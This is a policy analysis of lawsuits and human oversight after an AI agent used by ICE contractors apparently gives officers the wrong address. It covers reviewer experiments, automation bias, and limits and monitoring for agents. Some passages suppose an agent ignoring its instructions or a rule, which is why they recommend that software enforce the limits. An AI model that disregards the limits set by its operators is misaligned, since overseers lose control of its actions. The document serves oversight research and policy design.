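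Injunctions are harder to get than damages because the plaintiff must show a real threat of future harm. The Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Order Issued by the United States District Court* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to lift limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles. The Court did so that September without explanation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring, wrote that the plaintiffs probably lacked standing because they could not show that officers were likely to stop them again. Someone whose address was wrongly identified might meet this test more easily if the address remained in ICE's files, since officers could come back.

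Organisations can sometimes sue on behalf of their members. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Access to IRS Taxpayer Info Blocked in Federal Court* (2025) reported that, in the tax records case, Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that taxpayer and labour groups could challenge the IRS's sharing of data with ICE. She had earlier given the government 45 days to produce its internal record of the policy. Plaintiffs who challenge a federal policy usually get only such a record, not depositions like those Williams's lawyers took. If ICE never wrote down a decision about contractors' AI agents, its record might contain almost nothing about them.

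### Immunity

An individual officer can also claim qualified immunity, which protects officers from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Few courts have considered whether officers may rely on an address supplied by an AI agent, so a detective who trusted a score of 94 would probably have this defence. A single trial judge's decision, like the recent one in Kentucky about arrests based on AI, is not normally enough to clearly establish a right. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, which is one reason to sue the city as well.

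Federal officers have much stronger protection. The civil rights statute that Williams used covers state and local officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a damages claim against federal agents who had searched a man's home, but it has since refused nearly every attempt to extend that decision, including in a 2022 case against a Border Patrol agent. Illinois passed a law in December 2025 that lets people sue immigration officers for violating the Constitution, and the Justice Department challenged it in court.

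People can instead sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for ordinary wrongs such as trespass and false imprisonment. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Martin v. United States* concerned a mistake much like the one at Birch Road. FBI agents broke into the wrong house near Atlanta in 2017 after their team leader followed a satnav to it. The justices unanimously revived the family's lawsuit but told the lower court to decide whether an exception for officials' discretionary choices applied. ICE could similarly argue that how carefully to check an address is a discretionary choice. That argument would be weaker if officers had ignored a clear instruction to check.

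The Act also excludes mistakes by independent contractors. The government could therefore blame the contractor for the false address, and the contractor could blame the officers who decided to act on it.

Contractors have a defence if they did what the government validly told them to do. But the Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor loses this protection when it breaks the law and the government's instructions. ICE let its skip tracing contractors choose their own tools, which may help plaintiffs, because a contractor would struggle to show that ICE had told it to join two records without comparing birth dates. The plaintiff would still need to prove that the contractor owed a duty of care to a stranger whose data it held, which state courts might not accept.

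### Who could sue over Birch Road

| Who | Possible case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The sister | Trespass, against the United States, if officers entered without her consent or a judge's warrant | Officers may knock on a door like anyone else, so a brief visit is probably lawful |
| The Columbus man | False imprisonment, against the United States, if officers detained him; negligence, against the contractor | If officers never met him, he may have no injury that a court would recognise |
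| The Toledo man | Probably none | The mistake led officers away from him |
| An organisation with affected members | A challenge to ICE's use of agents as a policy | It must identify a policy and members who face a real risk |
| A journalist | A records lawsuit against ICE | ICE may not hold the log |

If Toledo's police had run the search, the sister or the Columbus man could sue under the same statute as Williams. They could argue that the city gave detectives an agent without teaching them that it mixes up people who share a name. To prove this, they would want evidence of earlier mistakes, which they might get through discovery.

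If officers entered the sister's house, she can sue over the entry without knowing about the agent, and her lawyer can ask why they chose that address. Even a small claim could then reveal the contract, the log and the contractor's other errors. A judge might limit questions about other cases, and the government might settle early to avoid answering them. She may also struggle to find a lawyer, because damages for a mistaken visit are much lower than for thirty hours in a cell, and the Tort Claims Act limits the lawyer's fee to a quarter of what she wins.

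Before she can sue the United States, she must file a claim with the agency and wait up to six months for an answer, with no right to discovery in the meantime. Her lawyer should therefore write to ICE and any known contractor immediately to ask them to preserve every record of how officers got the address. ICE would then risk penalties in court if it destroyed relevant records. A contractor that she has not threatened to sue may have no duty to keep its records, so the letter should say that she may sue the contractor too.

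## What human review can catch in an agent's work

A court can compensate the woman at 212 Birch Road only after officers have been to her house. A human check of the lead beforehand might have kept them away. DHS relies on such checks for ELITE, and many policies on police AI promise similar ones.

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs. A supervisor can approve a search before the agent runs it, an analyst can check a lead against the records it is based on, an officer can decide whether to act on the lead, and an auditor can examine a sample of leads afterwards. An agency that does only one of these can truthfully say it has human review.

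| Job | What the reviewer needs | What it could have caught in the Reyes search |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a search | The case file and a list of the databases, before the agent queries them; knowledge of the access rules | The tracking of the car and the search of the sister's posts |
| Checking a lead | The original records and time to read them; experience of how data brokers' files go wrong | The missing birth date |
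| Deciding to act | The result of the check, including any doubts; knowledge of the law on entering homes | The lack of evidence connecting the man in ICE's file with the house |
| Examining samples | The action log and a record of what officers found | A pattern of mix-ups between people with the same name, but only after the visit |

Every reviewer also needs the authority to refuse without penalty. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information, authority to act and a procedure for what happens next. ICE's draft plan for skip tracing lacked part of such a procedure. Under the draft, ICE would respond to an address reported by a contractor "by either closing the case or requesting document delivery". The draft did not mention sending a doubtful address back for more work, though the final contracts may.

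The incentives also discourage reviewers from rejecting leads. Contractors earn bonuses for speed, and an officer told to aim for eight arrests a day falls behind by spending the morning on one address. Reviewers may be blamed for a lost arrest if they reject a good lead, but may never hear about the bad leads they pass.

### How many reviewers, and for how long

If an agent returned a lead for each of the 50,000 names that ICE can send a contractor in a month, and a full-time reviewer worked 160 hours a month, the contractor or ICE would need

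staff = leads × minutes per lead ÷ (60 × 160)

At five minutes per lead, the checks would take about 4,167 hours a month, or 26 full-time staff. At thirty minutes, they would take 25,000 hours, or 156 staff. Contractors seem to be handling far fewer names now, so the current need is probably smaller. But an agency can double an agent's output in a day, faster than it can double its number of trained reviewers.

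Hiring reviewers would be a bigger obstacle than cost. At an illustrative $50 an hour, a thirty-minute check costs $25, far less than the $300 per address that one skip-tracing pilot was to pay its recruits. The delay may matter more to ICE. Matthew Elliston, an ICE assistant director, said that Palantir's technology had cut investigative work from hours to 10 or 15 minutes, according to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026). At that speed, a thirty-minute check would take at least twice as long as the investigative work.

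Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it on the right records. In the Reyes search, five minutes would have been enough if the analyst's screen had shown the two broker records side by side with the blank birth date marked. Spending thirty minutes on the agent's summary, the plate readings and the family photographs might have made things worse, because they all describe the Columbus man and are consistent with each other.

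Reviewers would also find it hard to stay alert because errors would be rare. If 2 per cent of leads were wrong, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would see a wrong one about every four hours. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites experiments in which people became worse at spotting mismatched pairs of faces over a long session and under time pressure.

Reviewers could instead spend five minutes on every lead and another 25 on leads with a warning sign. If a tenth of the leads had one, the work would take 39 staff instead of 156. A missing birth date or a house that belongs to someone else would be a better warning sign than a low confidence score, which would have missed Birch Road because it scored 94.

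### The 80 per cent success rate

Elliston told a conference in May 2026 that ICE's Palantir targeting system had a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for its earlier in-house system, FedScoop reported. Latin Post put the earlier rate at 27 per cent. The Palantir system is not an AI agent, but a company selling agents would probably advertise the same kind of number.

Elliston counted a visit as a success when officers "walk out with somebody in handcuffs", whoever that is. If officers made 100 visits and arrested someone at 80 of them, but ten of those arrests were only of a housemate or relative, Elliston would count 80 successes even though officers had arrested the right person only 70 times. If officers had led the Columbus man out of Birch Road in handcuffs, the visit would apparently have counted as a success, even if they had released him an hour later.

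The figure could also understate the system's accuracy, because some people officers failed to find may have been at work. It also covers only the visits officers chose to make. 404 Media reported that officers in the Oregon case favoured places with many pins on ELITE's map, and a visit to a crowded apartment building is more likely to end in an arrest, regardless of whom the lead was about. This may explain how Elliston could claim 80 per cent when, according to Biometric Update, the judge in that case highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" "not accurate".

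The comparison with the older system is also weak because ICE has not disclosed when or how it measured either rate. If officers became more willing to arrest bystanders between the two measurements, the success rate would have risen even with identical software.

Still, there is a good case that better leads spare people unnecessary visits. For example, if the two rates are accurate and each successful visit leads to one arrest, ICE would need about 33,333 visits to make 10,000 arrests at a 30 per cent success rate, and 23,333 of them would fail. At 80 per cent, it would need 12,500 visits, and 2,500 would fail. An agency that gave up the software but kept its arrest target would probably disturb many more households.

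The benefit depends on how many visits ICE makes. In the same illustration, 7,000 of 10,000 visits fail with the old system. The new system would produce as many failures at 35,000 visits, and 10,000 failures at 50,000 visits. Software that finds addresses faster makes such an increase possible. A lower failure rate therefore protects the public only if the number of visits grows by a smaller factor than the rate falls.

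### Experiments on people who check software

Face recognition provides some of the best evidence on reviewers, because the software usually returns a list of similar faces and leaves the choice to a person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave 36 students 300 such lists each. Each list held eight faces that commercial software had picked from Australian passport photographs. The students had to decide which of the eight, if any, was the person in a new photograph. For adults, whose old and new photographs were nearly ten years apart on average, the students were right only 45 per cent of the time.

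The researchers then tested 24 passport officers who used the software at work and had been in the job for eight years on average. The officers did no better than untrained people. A group of seven specialist examiners, who had much more training and did detailed comparisons, scored 20 percentage points higher.

Australian passport officers also struggled with the simpler task of comparing a photograph with a person standing in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), they accepted 14 per cent of the false photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained the difference, so an agency should test its reviewers before relying on them. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) examines which passport staff should check the lists and how to select them.

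These error rates don't transfer directly to address records. A blank birth date is easier to notice than a resemblance between two ageing faces. But unlike a passport officer, someone reviewing an address often can't see both of the items being compared.

A reviewer may also trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested this with 149 Americans recruited online. Participants compared a robber's face with three candidates that a program had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

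On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber (4.2, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others). But the scores did not affect whom they picked. The 110 people who chose a candidate split about evenly among the three. Only 37 people answered "none of them", which may be the more worrying result because all three candidates were presumably innocent.

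In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants most often wrongly picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. They were not professionals, and most did badly on a test of whether they had paid attention, so real reviewers might behave differently. However, Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners received computer-generated candidate lists in shuffled order. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

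Other research has found less automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. That is reassuring about algorithms, but people can also rely too much on human experts.

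This matters when an agency adds a second reviewer, as Detroit must for facial recognition leads. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), participants were told what a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had supposedly decided about the same images. Their own decisions moved towards that answer, whether it was right or wrong, and participants who were good at recognising faces were also influenced. A second analyst's approval of the Reyes lead would therefore add little if that analyst had already seen the first one's approval. Both analysts should compare the records separately, before they see the score of 94 or each other's answer.

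Officers can know that software makes mistakes and still act on weak evidence. An officer in the Oregon case testified that "you still do your checks" whatever the app shows, according to The Daily Beast. But in the operation at the centre of that case, officers watched a man get into a van, looked up its plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving, Biometric Update reported.

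### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
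2. Research shows that people are mostly unable to do this reliably.
3. Agencies and vendors nevertheless cite human oversight as a reason to accept tools that would otherwise seem too flawed to use.
4. The requirement therefore gives flawed tools legitimacy without making them safe, and shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the official who used it.

DHS relied partly on officers' review when it exempted ELITE from the safeguards for high-impact AI, which fits the third step. The Reyes case fits the fourth step, because ICE could blame the analyst who passed the lead, even though the analyst saw only the agent's answer.

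People do catch software errors in some workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect or abuse. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with other information about the family. An analyst who has the original broker records, rather than only the agent's summary, would be in a similar position.

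An unchecked lead is worse than a badly checked one, but Green does not propose to remove the reviewers. He wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He also wants the public to then be able to examine and approve the agency's justification.

Green's proposal delays new tools while agencies go on using older methods that may be worse. ICE's previous system, for example, had a success rate of about 30 per cent. That delay is a reason to test human review quickly rather than assume it works. An agency could mix leads it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch.

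It should also count the good leads they reject. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 leads are wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of these and mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the good leads. They then stop 600 wrong leads and 2,450 right ones, and 400 wrong addresses still reach officers. Four out of five rejections are mistakes, so managers might easily conclude that the reviewers are a nuisance. Yet a mistaken rejection usually costs the agency another search, while a missed error can bring officers to a stranger's door. (The percentages are invented; no agency has published real ones for people-finding software.)

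### Supervising an agent while it works

The analyst in the Reyes search could have watched the agent and stopped it at the second step, where it joined the two records. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) studied this kind of supervision with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. A language-model agent wrote a plan and carried it out, and people could get involved at both stages. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary. But a plan that merely looked plausible could mislead people about whether to trust the agent.

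The plan for finding Reyes was plausible: "Find the old address, look for later records, confirm with vehicle and social media data." A supervisor who approved it would have had no reason to expect the mistake, which came from the data the broker returned.

Supervisors also change their habits with experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approval for each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble.

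It is easier in programming than in tracing people to learn from experience which parts of an agent's work need attention. A programmer soon notices when a program doesn't run, but an analyst who sends off a wrong address may get no feedback.

Reviewers will probably see fewer errors as models improve, but the remaining errors could be harder to recognise. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) tested how well language models could work out which online accounts belong to the same person. At a setting where one in ten proposed matches was wrong, the method found up to 68 per cent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. The researchers could identify the wrong matches because they knew the right answers, which a police analyst normally doesn't.

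### Limits set before the search

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people cannot supervise agents only by reacting to what the agents do. Approving every action would remove the reason for using an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards may come too late to prevent harm. The paper proposes that the person responsible should set rules, values and limits before the agent starts, including when it must stop and hand over to a human. Afterwards, that person should read the log and improve the rules.

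The paper makes a philosophical argument for the idea but doesn't test it, and its main example is an agent that answers a researcher's email. The idea still suits people-finding agents quite well, because many of the dangerous steps are easy to describe in advance. The table applies four possible limits to the Reyes search.

| Limit | Effect on the Reyes search | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to search only named sources, and only for the person in the case | The agent could not have searched the sister's posts, but could still have joined the two men's records | The agency finds fewer people who live with relatives |
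| A supervisor's approval before any search of licence-plate or phone location data | The supervisor might have asked whether the car's owner was the man in the file | Staff time and delay; approvals may become automatic |
| Two independent sources for every address | No lead, provided that each source had to identify Reyes without relying on the agent's link | People with few records are harder to find |
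| An automatic stop when a full birth date is missing | The agent would have stopped before it looked for a car | Many correct links also wait for a human |

The two-source rule is the easiest to get wrong. The agent's three kinds of data for Birch Road all depended on the same mistaken link. More data about the Columbus man might have raised the score from 94 to 99, but the chance that the lead was correct would have risen only from 47 to 49.5 per cent, and it could not have exceeded 50 per cent without evidence about who he was. Two data brokers may not be independent sources either, because both may have copied the same record.

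ICE's draft plan was weaker than a two-source rule. It recommended several sources but did not require them, and it let the contractor decide whether to check the address in person. It also defined "verify" so broadly that it covered a visit that produced "inconclusive information". An agency that wants two independent sources would have to define "independent" and "verified" in the contract.

Requiring approval before sensitive searches would take fewer staff than thoroughly checking every lead. Suppose one search in five needs an approval that takes ten minutes. At 50,000 names a month, approvals would take about 1,667 hours, or ten full-time staff. An automatic stop that sent 15 per cent of cases to an analyst for thirty minutes each would require 23 more staff. Together, the two measures would need far fewer people than the 156 required to spend half an hour on every lead, and they would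 focus human attention on the points where the Reyes search went wrong. These percentages are again illustrative, and a stop that triggered in half of all cases would be much less attractive.

Agencies should also limit quantities, such as how many other people an agent may look up in one case. A limit of zero would have protected the sister, but it would also prevent an agent from finding a kidnapped child through the suspect's brother. In an emergency, a supervisor could lift the limit for a few hours, with a written reason. If supervisors did this every day, the agency would have to review whether the limit was too low or the supervisors were lifting it too readily.

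The software around the language model should enforce these limits. Instructing the model not to search relatives is weaker, because the agent may not follow the instruction. If the contractor's account has no access to plate readings until a supervisor approves, the agent cannot use them, however it interprets its instructions. A rule on matching birth dates is harder to enforce by restricting access, since the model may treat two records as one person's without issuing a command that the software could block. The contractor could make the agent submit each proposed link to an ordinary program that compares the dates.

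Even well-designed limits can fail at several points. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In a search like the one for Reyes, the agency might not have thought to write a rule about birth dates. It might have written "match dates of birth", and the software accepted a matching year. The agent might have ignored a clear rule, or the log might have recorded the breach but nobody read the log. Each failure has a different remedy and often a different person responsible, so an agency should find out which one occurred before it blames the analyst.

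### Who keeps watch after approval

An agency also needs staff who keep reviewing the limits once the agent is in use. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at German federal, state and local agencies about how they supervise digital projects. Separate data protection or cybersecurity units typically stepped in when something specific happened, such as a new project or feature, and could veto it. The agencies did not generally treat oversight as a continuing task after approval.

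An agent makes that arrangement less workable because it produces events all day that might need review. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do more of the oversight themselves, with some central supervision. For ICE, that would mean teaching analysts and field officers to recognise doubtful links between records, while a separate office monitors the error rate and can suspend the agent.

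The proposal is risky for law enforcement because the people who want the arrest would also be checking the lead. The interviewees also said that staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and few technical skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as one more burden. Six interviews, all with people from a course that Schmitz coordinated, can't show how common these problems are. None of the agencies was American, but an ICE field office under pressure to make arrests is unlikely to have more spare time than a German ministry.

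American agencies have little official guidance on these choices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. FedScoop reported in May that agencies still had no NIST framework specifically for AI agents. A standard format for permissions and logs would be particularly useful, because a city could then require it in a contract without designing its own.

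The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which like ICE belongs to DHS, published a guide with foreign partners on 7 May. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) lists the guide's main warnings, including "privilege creep", where an agent gradually gains more access than it needs, and incomplete records of what an agent did. Both warnings apply to a people-finding agent that gets a new database every few months. However, the guide is about cybersecurity, and a secure agent can still confuse two men called Daniel Reyes.

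CISA also advises agencies to start with low-risk uses and to avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Searching for people to arrest is a poor first use by that standard. An agency could start by searching for people who would be glad to be found, such as the owners of unclaimed property. The agency would learn how often the agent confuses people with the same name, and the worst result of a mistake would usually be a misdirected letter.
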